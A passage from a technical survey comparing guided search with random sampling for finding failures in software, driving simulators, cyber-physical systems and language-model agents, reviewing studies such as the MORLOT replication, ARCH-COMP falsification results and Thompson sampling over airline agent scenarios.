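Adaptive stress testing seeks out failures, so it doesn't show how often a system will fail. Two older methods, importance sampling and splitting, also produce more failures than ordinary use would, but they correct for this, so they can estimate the failure rate.

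In importance sampling, the tester draws configurations from a distribution q that makes failures more common than they are under the real distribution D. Each failure then counts for less, according to how much more often q produces that configuration. With n trials, the estimate of the failure rate is

(1/n) Σ Fᵢ · D(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where Fᵢ is 1 if trial i failed and 0 if it passed.

In the earlier example of the booking agent, the combination that causes failure comes up once in 10,000 requests in real use but once in 50 uniform draws. Each failure in a uniform sample should therefore count as 1/200 of a failure. A sample of 1,000 uniform draws contains 20 failures on average, which gives an estimate of 20 × (1/200) / 1,000, or one in 10,000. The standard error is about 22% of the estimate. Sampling that imitates real use would need about 200,000 draws to be as precise.

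If the tester chooses q in advance, this is still random sampling. It becomes guided if the tester uses earlier results to improve q. The cross-entropy method does this by repeatedly shifting q towards the configurations that came closest to failure. In either case, if q almost never produces a configuration that often fails in real use, the estimate will usually be too low, and the tester won't be able to tell from the results.

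Splitting divides the route to a rare failure into stages. For two aircraft, the stages might be coming within 5,000 feet of each other, then 2,000 feet, and so on down to a near mid-air collision. The tester runs a batch of simulations and saves the state of each one that reaches the first stage. The next batch starts from those saved states with new random events. To estimate the failure rate, the tester multiplies together the share of each batch that reached its next stage.

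Suppose a simulation must get through six stages to fail, and it has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each stage it reaches. The failure rate is then one in a million. In the ideal case, where restarted simulations behave like independent draws, 1,000 runs at each stage estimate this rate with a standard error of about 23%. Direct random sampling would need about 18 million runs to match that precision. As in the six-setting example, the tester saves runs by keeping each partial success instead of waiting for all six at once. But splitting works only if the tester can restart the system from a saved state and the stages lie on the way to failure.

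### Which programs favour which method

All these methods depend on features of the system under test, so it would help to know in advance which systems suit guided search. In *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing*, Neelofar, Smith-Miles and colleagues (2023) looked for such features in about 1,100 Java classes. They ran random testing and five evolutionary methods in the same tool, EvoSuite, for 120 seconds per class, and repeated every run ten times. They counted a method as good on a class if its branch coverage was within 5% of the best method's.

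Neelofar and colleagues measured 76 features of each class, selected nine that helped predict performance, and used them to map the classes in two dimensions, with similar classes close together. They then outlined the region of the map where each method was reliably good.

| Method | Share of the map where it was good |
|---|---|
| MOSA | 63.7% |
| DynaMOSA | 48.1% |
| Whole-suite search with an archive | 43.2% |
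| MIO | 33.5% |
| Genetic search for one branch at a time | 3.8% |
| Random testing | 1.3% |

MOSA, the most successful method, tries to cover all the remaining branches at once and keeps the best test it finds for each. The simplest genetic search divides its time equally among the branches, including those no test can reach. Its region was hardly larger than that of random testing. Using fitness scores was therefore not enough, and most of the difference came from how the search used them and divided its time.

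These results are much less favourable to random testing than those of Shamshiri and colleagues, who found no significant difference on most classes. One reason is that Neelofar and colleagues left out many of the simplest classes, on which every method does well. Random testing did best on simple classes with little nesting and few blocks of error-handling code, and worse on classes that depended on many others.

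However, these percentages are shares of the map's area, not of the classes. Where two methods' regions overlapped, Neelofar and colleagues assigned the overlap to the method with more consistent results, so the 1.3% may leave out places where random testing also did well.

The features are also better at predicting which classes are hard than which method will do better. Dependence on other classes, for example, correlated at −0.57 with random testing's coverage and at −0.54 with MOSA's. The 76 features included counts of gradient and plateau branches, which Shamshiri and colleagues had used to explain when guidance helps, but neither count was among the final nine. This result adds no support for their explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, because the selection removed features that overlapped with others. The study measured branch coverage rather than failures found.

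### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Neelofar and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem as a reason not to expect any one method to win on every program. David Wolpert and William Macready published its best-known version in 1997. It concerns a finite set of configurations, each of which has one of a finite number of possible scores. A function f specifies the score of every configuration. The theorem considers only search methods that never try the same configuration twice. For any two such methods a and b, any number of trials m, and any sequence of scores y₁, …, yₘ, it says that

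Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, m, a) = Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, m, b),

where both sums run over every possible function f. If all functions are equally likely, every method therefore has the same chance of producing any given sequence of scores. An elaborate optimizer does no better on average than a shuffled list, on any measure that depends only on the scores.

This is because choosing f uniformly from all possible functions means choosing each configuration's score independently, so the scores a search has already found can't help predict the others.

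Real systems are very unlikely to behave this way. If each of the million configurations in the six-setting example either passed or failed, choosing a function uniformly would mean tossing a coin for each one. Almost every system produced this way would fail in about half its configurations, and a slight change to one setting would be as likely to reverse the result as to preserve it. People write programs with rules that apply to many inputs at once, so the result for one input often helps predict the results for similar inputs.

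The theorem also holds for a smaller collection of functions if all functions in it are equally likely and shuffling the scores among the configurations always produces another function in the collection. So no method has an advantage when the agent fails only if all six settings are right, all other configurations score the same, and the failure is equally likely to be anywhere. The theorem doesn't cover the case in which the score rises with each correct setting, because most shuffles would destroy that pattern.

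The theorem therefore rules out a method that is best on every possible system, but it does not show that guided search and random sampling are equally good on the systems people build. Guided search can beat random sampling on those systems if the scores from earlier trials contain information about where the failures are, and testers have to find out by experiment whether they do.

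## Driving simulators and control systems: do the reported advantages survive a fair comparison?

Self-driving cars and control systems look like good candidates for guided search. Each trial in a driving simulator can take minutes, so saving trials matters, and the simulator supplies distances and speeds that the search can use as a fitness signal. Researchers have reported large advantages over random sampling on such systems. Some of these advantages remain when random sampling is run under the same conditions, but one well-known advantage disappeared.

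### The MORLOT replication

Haq, Shin and Briand (2023), in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, introduced MORLOT, a tool that tests self-driving systems with reinforcement learning. They ran it in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, to test TransFuser, which then ranked first on CARLA's public leaderboard. They reported that MORLOT found violations of more safety requirements than random sampling did in the same time.

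In each simulation, TransFuser drives a car along a short route with another vehicle in front and a pedestrian nearby. MORLOT controls the front vehicle, the pedestrian and the weather. At every step it picks one of 17 small actions, such as slightly increasing the front vehicle's throttle or thickening the fog. TransFuser must meet six requirements: stay in its lane, avoid the vehicle in front, avoid the pedestrian, avoid fixed objects, finish the route in time and obey traffic rules.

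For five of these, MORLOT receives a reward of 1/distance at each step, where distance is how far the car is from violating the requirement, and a reward of one million for a violation. For traffic rules, it receives a reward only when the car breaks one. MORLOT uses Q-learning, and for each requirement it keeps a separate table of the total reward to expect from each action in each situation. At each step, it uses the table for the requirement that had the highest reward at the previous step, ignoring requirements the car has already violated.

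Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the experiment with the original code. They found an undocumented setting named "RL" that changed how the program detected collisions. It should have been off for random sampling, so that the program used the simulator's collision sensors. But it was on by default, which meant the program counted a collision for random sampling only if the calculated distance between two objects fell to zero.

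In most of the collisions that the sensors detected, the calculated distance was small but still above zero, so most of the crashes that random sampling caused were not counted. MORLOT's crashes were counted because its code set the distance to zero whenever a sensor reported a collision.

Giamattei and colleagues compared MORLOT with random sampling under both settings. They ran each method 20 times on each of three routes (a straight road, a left turn and a right turn), twice as many runs per route as Haq and colleagues had done. Each run was a four-hour search, so the experiment took 720 hours of computing. The table gives the average number of violations per run.

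| Route | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, without sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

Without the sensors, random sampling found no collisions with the vehicle in front in any of its 60 runs. With the sensors, it found an average of 1.50 per run on the straight road, 9.20 on the left turn and 0.45 on the right turn.

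The main measure in both studies was the share of the six requirements for which a method found at least one violation in a run. MORLOT and random sampling with sensors always found violations of two to four requirements, while random sampling without sensors never found violations of more than two. In pairwise significance tests, MORLOT's advantage over random sampling without sensors had a p-value below 0.0001 on every route. Against random sampling with sensors, the p-values were 1.00, 0.86 and 1.00. These values don't prove that the two methods are equally good, but any real difference is probably small, because their average violation counts were within 7% of each other on every route and they found violations at about the same speed.

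With the default setting, Giamattei and colleagues reproduced the advantage that Haq and colleagues had reported. Repeating the experiment exactly would therefore have seemed to confirm that reinforcement learning works, even though the advantage came from using a stricter oracle for the baseline.

Giamattei and colleagues also investigated why MORLOT's guidance added so little. They found that MORLOT rarely returned to a situation in which it had learned something. It describes each situation by 19 numbers, including exact positions and speeds, and treats any new combination as a new situation, so its tables grew by almost one row per step.

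The rewards were also misleading. The car almost never hit fixed objects but often passed close to them, so the requirement to avoid hitting them had the third-highest average reward. Once MORLOT had violated the easier requirements, it spent the rest of its time trying to violate this one, without success. The reward for failing to finish the route fell as the car advanced, almost regardless of what MORLOT did.

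### A learner that did beat random sampling

Giamattei and colleagues then improved their learner by replacing its table with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action and can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. They also reduced the task to a single requirement, avoiding the vehicle in front. Their first experiment had shown that violating this requirement was possible but not trivial on every route. Each simulation now ended once TransFuser hit or overtook that vehicle.

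Each method again ran 20 times per route for four hours. The deep learner caused about twice as many collisions as random sampling on the straight road (p = 0.004) and the right turn (p = 0.003), but significantly fewer on the left turn (p = 0.002). The old table-based learner was no better than random sampling on any route, even with only one requirement to pursue, so the deep learner's advantage on the first two routes seems to come from its neural network.

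On the straight road, the deep learner found its first collision about an hour earlier than random sampling on average. But when Giamattei and colleagues compared the number of collisions over all four hours, using the area under the curve, the advantage was significant only on the right turn. The learner did no better than random sampling for the first 50 minutes, while it was still choosing many of its actions at random, so a one-hour comparison would have shown little or no benefit.

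The left turn shows that a search can improve its score on a sensible fitness signal without finding many failures. The deep learner earned a steady reward by steering the front vehicle back towards TransFuser's car. This reduced the average distance between them, as intended, but rarely caused a collision on this route. On the right turn, the same manoeuvre pushed the front vehicle into roadside obstacles, where it blocked the lane and TransFuser ran into it.

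Random sampling did well on the left turn because the available actions and the shape of the road happened to make a collision likely. Only four of the 17 actions affect the front vehicle's speed or steering, and random choices among them tend to cancel out, so the vehicle usually went straight ahead and hit an obstacle at the start of the bend. It stopped partly in the lane, and TransFuser drove into the back of it. The result could have been different with another set of actions.

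In all the failures that Giamattei and colleagues examined on the three routes, the front vehicle had stopped partly in TransFuser's lane. On the two routes where the deep learner had an advantage, it therefore produced this kind of collision more often rather than finding more kinds of failure.

### Searching around near misses

Foresee, a more recent driving tool described in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, 2025), uses guidance to decide which part of a simulation to explore. It starts from simulations that ended without a collision and searches the recorded positions and speeds for near misses, where another road user came close to the car's predicted path. It ranks these moments by risk, then reruns a few seconds around the riskiest ones with a small change, such as replacing a nearby car with a faster model or altering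 that car's steering.

The random baseline makes the same cuts and changes, but at randomly chosen moments. This is a well-designed control because only the choice of moment differs. The comparison does not show whether working from near misses is better than drawing entirely new scenarios at random.

Naziri and colleagues tested two driving systems, InterFuser and a version of TransFuser, on routes in CARLA. In their main comparison, they took up to four moments from each route, cut a ten-second clip around each and ran four altered versions of every clip. They repeated the experiment three times.

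| System under test | Foresee (mean collisions) | Random moments (mean collisions) | Foresee's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 93.7 | 32.7 | 187% |
| TransFuser | 28.3 | 20.7 | 37% |
| Both | 122.0 | 53.3 | 129% |

The 129% in the paper's abstract combines both systems and describes neither well, because InterFuser accounts for more than three-quarters of Foresee's collisions. For TransFuser, Naziri and colleagues calculated a standardized effect size of 0.11, which they describe as very small. They also say Foresee is 2.49 times as fast as the random baseline, but this is a ratio of areas under the curves of collisions over time. A method that finds more collisions has a larger area even if it finds its first one no sooner, so the ratio partly repeats the result in the table.

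Another of their experiments shows that the choice of signal matters. They replaced Foresee's ranking with a simpler rule that selected any moment when another road user came within a fixed distance of the car. On InterFuser, the simpler rule found 30 collisions from 335 moments, no more than choosing moments at random. Foresee's full ranking, which also accounts for whether the two paths will cross, found about 93 from 274. On TransFuser, the simpler rule found slightly more collisions than the full ranking, 34 against 28, but needed more than twice as many moments.

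Naziri and colleagues also tried cutting a clip around every second of the InterFuser simulations. This method found 233 collisions in 66.5 hours, while Foresee found about 94 in 6.4 hours. Foresee is the better choice for a tester with limited time, although it missed most of the collisions that the slower method found.

A further experiment applied Foresee to routes on which DriveFuzz, an existing guided tool, had found no failure. DriveFuzz had found 33 failures on the InterFuser routes, and Foresee found 31 more. The experiment had no random baseline, so it doesn't show how many of the 31 a random choice of moments would also have found.

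These comparisons are harder to interpret because driving simulations can give different results when repeated. Amini, Naseri and Nejati found that this problem, known as flakiness, was common in two open-source simulators and could significantly change the results of randomized search methods (*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2024).

Suppose two methods each propose 20 scenarios, and every scenario has a 30% chance of ending in a collision. The methods are equally good and should average six collisions each. But if the tester runs each scenario only once, one method will, by chance, produce at least three more collisions than the other in nearly two out of five comparisons.

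Flakiness can also mislead a guided search. If the search tries each scenario once, it will keep some that came close to a collision only by chance, and then run more trials on variations of them. Random sampling avoids this problem. Repeating the whole search shows how much its results vary, and the 20 runs per route by Giamattei and colleagues show this much better than the three repetitions in the Foresee study.

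### The robustness score

In driving, researchers have to choose a fitness signal, and distance can be a poor choice. For many control systems, a program can calculate the signal from the requirement itself. Engineers write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities may change over time, and the program gives each simulation a robustness score. The score is positive if the system met the requirement and negative if it violated it, and its size is the margin. Falsification is then a search for an input that makes the score negative.

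Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate the score with a simulated car that has an automatic gearbox. One requirement, AT1, says that the car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Its robustness score is

ρ = 120 − (highest speed in the first 20 seconds).

The tester sets the throttle at seven points in time and the brake at three, and the program fills in the values between them. With no braking and full throttle at only the first three points, the car reaches 119.6, so the score is about 0.4. With full throttle at all seven, it reaches 120.2 and the score is about −0.2, which is a failure.

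More complicated requirements combine several scores. If a condition must always be true, the program takes its lowest score over the period. If it must be true at some point, the program takes its highest score. For two conditions joined by "and", the program takes the lower score, and for two joined by "or", the higher.

These rules can hide progress. Requirement AT6a says that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car must stay below a speed of 35 for the first four seconds. To violate it, the car has to gain speed quickly while the engine turns slowly. The score is

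ρ = max(highest engine speed − 3,000, 35 − highest car speed in the first four seconds).

If the engine reaches 4,000 revolutions per minute, the score is 1,000 however fast the car is going. The car's speed can't affect the score unless the engine's highest speed is within 35 revolutions per minute of the limit. Some falsification tools deal with this by putting the quantities on a common scale.

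Other requirements concern which gear the car is in. Gears change in whole steps, so many different inputs can get the same score. When they do, the search has as little guidance as it does at the plateau branches that Shamshiri and colleagues found in ordinary software.

### Random sampling and the best competition tools

Developers of falsification tools compare them each year in a competition called ARCH-COMP. According to the *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), entrants run their own tools on a shared set of simulated systems and submit the inputs they find, and an organizer checks that these inputs violate the requirements. Each tool usually has ten runs per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per run.

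Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared uniform random sampling with the best 2025 tool on 21 of the requirements. They also tested their own method, LLM-Falsifier, in which a language model proposes each input after reading the results of earlier ones. To save money, they limited it to 100 simulations per run. Each cell in the table below shows how many of the ten runs found a failure, followed by the mean number of simulations in those runs. AT is the automatic gearbox, NN is a controller for a floating magnet, CC is a line of cars following one another, F16 is a system that stops a fighter jet from hitting the ground, and SC is a steam condenser.

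| Requirement | Random sampling | Best 2025 tool | LLM-Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 0 | 10; 4.8 | 10; 1.0 |
| AT2 | 10; 7.6 | 10; 2.1 | 10; 1.0 |
| AT51 | 1; 923.0 | 10; 8.7 | 0 |
| AT52 | 10; 4.1 | 10; 1.3 | 10; 1.3 |
| AT53 | 10; 18.6 | 10; 1.1 | 10; 2.3 |
| AT54 | 3; 932.0 | 10; 2.4 | 0 |
| AT6a | 10; 74.4 | 10; 7.4 | 10; 3.3 |
| AT6b | 10; 251.3 | 10; 6.2 | 10; 4.7 |
| AT6c | 10; 185.2 | 10; 5.9 | 10; 4.8 |
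| AT6abc | 10; 58.8 | 10; 6.4 | 10; 3.1 |
| NN | 10; 38.6 | 10; 2.0 | 1; 97.0 |
| NNβ | 0 | 10; 30.9 | 0 |
| NNx | 0 | 10; 192.3 | 10; 1.0 |
| CC1 | 10; 10.4 | 10; 3.6 | 10; 1.0 |
| CC2 | 10; 15.4 | 10; 3.0 | 10; 1.0 |
| CC3 | 10; 77.9 | 10; 5.7 | 10; 1.7 |
| CC4 | 0 | 10; 176.7 | 5; 58.6 |
| CC5 | 10; 28.5 | 10; 31.4 | 10; 17.1 |
| CCx | 7; 338.1 | 10; 110.5 | 10; 9.0 |
| F16 | 0 | 10; 1.0 | 10; 1.0 |
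| SC | 0 | 10; 45.1 | 0 |

On each of the 21 requirements, the best tool found a failure in every run. FReaK was the best tool on 20 of them. It builds a simplified mathematical model of the system from simulations, calculates which input should give the lowest robustness score, and tries that input on the real system.

Random sampling also succeeded in every run on 12 requirements. On five of these it needed fewer than 20 simulations on average, so FReaK could save only a few. On AT6b, however, FReaK averaged 6.2 simulations and random sampling 251.3. On CC5, random sampling needed slightly fewer simulations than the best tool, but with ten runs each the difference could easily be due to chance.

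On six requirements, random sampling never found a failure. If it used all 1,500 simulations in each of its ten runs, it ran 15,000 without finding one. A failure rate of one in 5,000 would produce this result only about 5% of the time, so these failures are probably rarer than that under uniform sampling.

But a failure can be rare under uniform sampling and still be easy to find. Full throttle without braking is enough to violate AT1. Uniform sampling hardly ever produces this input, because several throttle values have to be close to the maximum while the brake stays close to zero. Only six of the ten values affect the first 20 seconds. If a tester drew each value only from the two ends of its range, all six would be right once in 64 trials on average, without any guidance. This distribution would be a poor choice for AT6a, where a violation requires moderate throttle, but a tester could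 divide the trials between this distribution and the uniform one.

The shape of the inputs also matters. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) measured how often random inputs violated each requirement in 2,000 simulations. They violated AT51, which concerns first gear, about 9% of the time, so random sampling should need about 11 simulations on average to find a violation. In the comparison by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, random sampling succeeded in only one run out of ten. This is probably because Kundu and colleagues used inputs that jump from one value to the next, while the other comparison allowed smooth changes. Sudden changes in throttle probably make the gearbox shift in and out of first gear more often.

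LLM-Falsifier ranked first or tied for first on 14 of the 21 requirements, even with its smaller budget. On six of them, it found a failure with its first simulation in every run. Guidance can't explain these successes, because there were no earlier results to learn from. The language model's input included the names "throttle" and "brake" and the requirement that the speed stay below 120, which was enough to suggest full throttle. In effect, it was sampling from a much better distribution than the uniform one.

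Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested the value of these names with a smaller model. When the prompt gave only numbered inputs and robustness scores, the model succeeded on AT1 in nine runs out of ten and needed 25.2 simulations on average. Adding the names and the requirement raised its success to ten out of ten and cut the average to 1.4 simulations. But on CC5, the same information reduced the number of successful runs from ten to five. On the magnet controller, NN, even the larger model succeeded in only one run, while random sampling succeeded in all ten and needed 38.6 simulations on average.

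People can also supply such knowledge. According to *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), the developers of the tool ATheNA studied the inner workings of each system and wrote fitness functions by hand. For AT1, their function rewards high throttle and low braking. For AT51, they ignored the robustness score and directed the search towards throttle values of 35%, 0% and 50% at the first three points. A search that starts with so much of the answer may be useful to a tester who knows the system well, but its success is weak evidence of how a search would do without that knowledge.

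### Which benchmarks stay in the comparison

Random sampling does well on so many of these requirements that the result of a comparison depends on which ones the researchers include. In *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, Peltomäki and Porres (2025) deliberately left out the easy requirements when they tested OGAN, which trains one neural network to predict an input's robustness score and another to generate inputs with low predicted scores.

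For each requirement, they ran 50 uniform random searches of 75 simulations each, and excluded it if more than half of the searches found a failure. This removed nine requirements from the 2023 competition, including CC1, CC2, CC5 and all four that concern gears. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2024) applied the same rule when evaluating WOGAN, a related tool that learns to generate many different failing inputs.

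The rule corresponds to a particular failure rate. Random sampling has an even chance of finding a failure in 75 trials when

p = 1 − 0.5^(1/75) ≈ 0.0092,

or about one in 109. The requirements that remain are therefore roughly those for which random sampling needs more than 109 trials on average.

Excluding the easy requirements is reasonable, because if every method finds a failure within a few simulations, the differences between them are small and mostly due to chance. OGAN also begins with 75 uniform random simulations, so on an easy requirement it would usually succeed before its neural networks had generated anything. Even on three of the harder requirements that were kept, OGAN's mean was below 75 simulations, so at least some of its successes must have come from this random start. If the easy requirements had been included, even more of its results would have come from random sampling.

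However, the rule also changes what an average means. In the table from Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, random sampling found a failure in 62% of its runs across all 21 requirements, and the best tool found one in 100%, a lead of 38 percentage points. For ten of the requirements, random sampling needs fewer than 109 simulations on average to find a failure. Leaving those ten out of the same results lowers random sampling's success rate to 28% and widens the best tool's lead to 72 points.

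Peltomäki and Porres also excluded two of the hardest requirements, reasoning that there was nothing to compare because at most one competition tool had managed to violate each. They acknowledge that OGAN failed on both. For WOGAN, they left out a pacemaker whose robustness score takes only a few values and so would have given a guided search little information.

Peltomäki and Porres also used a driving benchmark from AmbieGen, a tool that generates roads for testing self-driving cars. In the benchmark, a simplified car tries to follow a winding road and fails if it strays too far. They set the permitted distance at 4.40 to make failures hard for random search to find. Fewer than 20% of random searches found a failure within 300 simulations, which implies a failure rate below about one in 1,300. This makes the benchmark a useful test of whether WOGAN can find rare failures, but it can't show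 how rare failures are in real lane-keeping systems, because the researchers chose the rarity.

Peltomäki and Porres state their rules and name the requirements they removed, so readers can tell which systems the results apply to. A tester whose system fails once in 20 trials would learn little from an average over requirements that are violated in fewer than one in 109 random trials. A simple alternative to leaving requirements out is to publish, as Kundu and colleagues do, the share of random simulations that violated each one. Readers can then find the requirements that were violated about as often as they expect their own system to fail.

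## Language-model agents: do failures give a search anything to follow?

A driving simulator can measure how close a car came to a crash, but the booking agent's database check, like most tests of language-model agents, returns only right or wrong. To guide a search for such an agent's failures, a tester first has to find a fitness signal and then check that it leads towards failures.

### Why agents are harder to search than simulators

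*Coverage, Not Credit* (Ge, 2026) describes tuning small tool-using agents rather than testing them. The reward was one point for solving the task, plus partial credit of 0.15 for choosing the right tool and 0.15 for a valid call. Ge shifted the model's parameters slightly in opposite directions and compared the rewards to decide how to adjust it. In one set-up, the shifts left the agent's output unchanged in all 18 trials, so the rewards were identical and the search had no direction to follow. A failure search changes the agent's circumstances instead of its parameters, so the agent's wording will usually change, but the verdict may stay the same through hundreds of changes.

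The verdict can also change between runs of the same configuration. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury set their agent's temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from its choice of words, but the same scenario could still pass in one trial and fail in the next. They cite a study of coding agents, also run at temperature zero, in which the overall score moved by two to six percentage points depending on which run the researchers counted.

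Many of the settings are text, which has no natural measure of distance. Replacing "change" with "cancel" in a customer's request alters one word, but the agent then needs different tools and rules. Testers can convert text into lists of numbers called embeddings, which should be similar for texts with similar meanings. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this on descriptions of 12 agent failures that the researchers had sorted by hand into three kinds. The average similarity was 0.704 for failures of the same kind and 0.656 for failures of different kinds, so a search that relied on these raw embeddings would hardly have distinguished the three kinds. Subtracting the average embedding from each one widened the gap from 0.048 to 0.162.

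### Substitutes for a distance to failure

Some testers get a graded score for any task by asking a second language model, called a judge, to rate each transcript, for example from 1 to 10. However, the score reflects how bad the conversation looks to the judge, so a search can improve it by producing clumsy conversations that still end correctly. Testers can also ask a judge to predict which tests will cause failures before running them. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) reports that, for agents that keep notes between conversations, these predictions were competitive in some settings but unreliable across memory systems and sets of tasks.

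Partial task completion is easier to check, but it can be a misleading measure of how close an agent is to failure. If a customer asks for three changes, the tester can treat making two as closer to failure than making all three. But an agent that makes all three and then issues a refund twice shows no sign of failure by this measure until its last step. Another agent that stops at the first timeout and tells the customer the system is down has completed nothing, but it may have done exactly what its policy requires.

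The probabilities that the model assigns to each possible word can provide a smoother signal if the tester can see them. Ge added the probability of the correct tool, arguments and answer to the reward, which gave the search a signal even when the output stayed the same. Testers can't see these probabilities for many commercial models, and Ge's method also requires knowing the correct output in advance.

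A search can also use a configuration's past failure rate. This rate is directly relevant, but estimating it takes several trials, and it is unavailable for configurations that nobody has run. For those, the search can use task features, such as whether a request involves a payment, if tasks with the same features tend to fail for the same reasons.

Finally, testers can look for new behaviour, much as a fuzzer looks for new code. In *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, a search guided by how many stored notes the agent had reached did reach more of them, but it did not find correspondingly more failures. A search that also looked for new ways of using the same notes found more distinct failures in the same number of runs. *FLARE* (2026), which applies coverage-guided fuzzing to groups of cooperating agents, reports that many of these systems are still so simple that an ordinary run covers the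 basic behaviours, which leaves little new behaviour to reward.

A language model that proposes the next test from past transcripts may not use the information in them. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, asked language models to choose experiments in biology and chemistry. Shuffling the results of earlier experiments did not change the models' performance, and conventional optimizers consistently did better. These findings may not hold for newer models or for agent testing, but testers can easily check by shuffling the passes and failures in the model's record of past tests. If the model still finds as many failures, its success comes from prior knowledge rather than feedback.

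### Thompson sampling on 70 airline scenarios

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury avoid the problem of text by searching a fixed list of 70 airline scenarios from τ-bench, using each scenario's record of passes and failures to guide the search.

The impact score, I, weights failures by their consequences. It is 5 if the task involves an irreversible action, 4 if it changes data and involves a payment or needs confirmation, 3 for other data changes, and 1 if the agent only looks something up. These scores depend on the task description and never change during the search.

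Thompson sampling represents what the tester knows about a scenario's failure rate with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. Every scenario starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats all failure rates as equally likely. After s failures and r passes, the distribution is

Beta(1 + s, 1 + r), with mean (1 + s) / (2 + s + r).

For each scenario, the program draws a failure rate from that scenario's Beta distribution and multiplies it by the scenario's impact score. It runs the scenario with the highest product, then updates that scenario's distribution with the result.

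Suppose a cancellation scenario with an impact score of 5 has failed three times and passed once. Its distribution is Beta(4, 2), with a mean of 0.67. A flight lookup with an impact score of 1 has failed all four times, which gives Beta(5, 1) and a mean of 0.83. A refund scenario with an impact score of 5 has not been tried. If the draws are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7, the products are 3.0, 0.9 and 3.5, so the program runs the refund scenario. If it passes, its distribution becomes Beta(1, 2) and its mean falls from 0.5 to 0.33. The program will choose it less often but can still return to it, because some of its draws will be high.

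A second version also uses task features. After every trial, it fits a statistical model to all the results so far and predicts a failure rate for each scenario, including the untried ones. The prediction counts as much as two extra trials. If the model predicts an 80% failure rate for the untried refund, that scenario's distribution starts at Beta(2.6, 1.4) instead of Beta(1, 1).

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tested each method by replaying the 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o agent rather than running new ones. Whenever a method chose a scenario, it received one of that scenario's recorded results, and it could use each result only once. They repeated this 30 times, with the results in a different order each time.

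They also tested two greedy rules. One usually runs the scenario with the highest observed failure rate, and the other usually runs the scenario with the highest product of failure rate and impact. Both choose at random one time in ten. They also treat untried scenarios as if they always fail, which makes the search more likely to try them. The perfect-information bound is the highest score a tester who already knew every result could achieve. The table gives the average total impact of the failures found.

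| Method | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (each scenario in turn) | 62.2 | 124.1 | 372.3 | 858.0 |
| Random | 59.9 | 123.7 | 367.2 | 870.5 |
| Greedy, failure rate only | 166.2 | 357.2 | 708.3 | 1,056.2 |
| Greedy, failure rate × impact | 205.3 | 382.1 | 830.1 | 1,056.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 204.5 | 365.1 | 908.4 | 1,054.0 |
| Thompson sampling with task features | 215.4 | 374.7 | 906.2 | 1,053.6 |
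| Perfect-information bound | 250.0 | 470.0 | 1,006.0 | 1,057.0 |

With 50 trials, Thompson sampling with task features scored about 3.5 times as much as uniform allocation and reached 86% of the bound. It ran 2.8% of its trials on the 24 scenarios that never failed, compared with 34.2% for uniform allocation. The advantage was smaller at 700 trials because every method had used most of the recorded results by then.

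Most of the gain does not require Thompson sampling. At 50 trials, the greedy rule that included impact achieved 93% of the improvement over uniform allocation, and at 100 trials it had the highest average score. Thompson sampling was clearly better than the greedy rules at 300 trials, scoring about 908 compared with 830 for the better greedy rule. The task features helped significantly only at 50 and 100 trials, and by no more than about 5%.

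### What the allocation score counts

The score gives full credit for every failure, including repeated failures of the same scenario. Each scenario has between 6 and 17 recorded trials, so three scenarios with 17 trials each could fill a budget of 50. It would take five scenarios with the average of about 12 trials, or nine with the minimum of 6. A method could therefore come close to the bound by repeatedly running a few scenarios that nearly always fail.

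Uniform allocation runs all 70 scenarios before repeating any, so with 50 trials it cannot repeat one. Judging by the cost figures that Maji and Ghose Chowdhury report, it found about 22 failures, each of which must have come from a different scenario. Thompson sampling with task features found about 44 failures, but these could have come from far fewer scenarios. Uniform allocation might therefore have found failures in more scenarios. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury show how each method spread its trials across scenarios only for the largest budget, and they acknowledge that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding a greater variety.

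Repeated failures are still useful to a tester who wants to know how often a serious problem occurs. But the replay limits repetition, because a method has to move on once it has used a scenario's recorded trials. With a live agent, the method could run one always-failing cancellation scenario 50 times and score 250, the same as the bound, despite finding only one problem.

Guidance only doubled the number of failed trials, from 22 to 44. The rest of the 3.5-fold advantage came from choosing scenarios with higher impact scores, which the tester knew before running any trials. Uniform and random allocation ignored those scores, so a fairer random baseline would draw more often from scenarios with high scores. If the tester drew only from scenarios with an impact score of 5, and these failed as often as the whole set, 50 trials would score about 105 without using any earlier results. Their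 actual failure rate could be higher or lower, so an experiment is needed to measure how much of the remaining advantage comes from learning.

Failures were also common. The cost figures imply that about 350 of the 824 trials (42%) failed, so random sampling would need fewer than three trials on average to find one. The study therefore shows that results can help a tester focus on scenarios that fail often, but not that they help with rare failures. It also covers only one agent in one domain. The 30 repetitions reorder the same results, so they don't show how much the advantage would vary with another agent or set of tasks.

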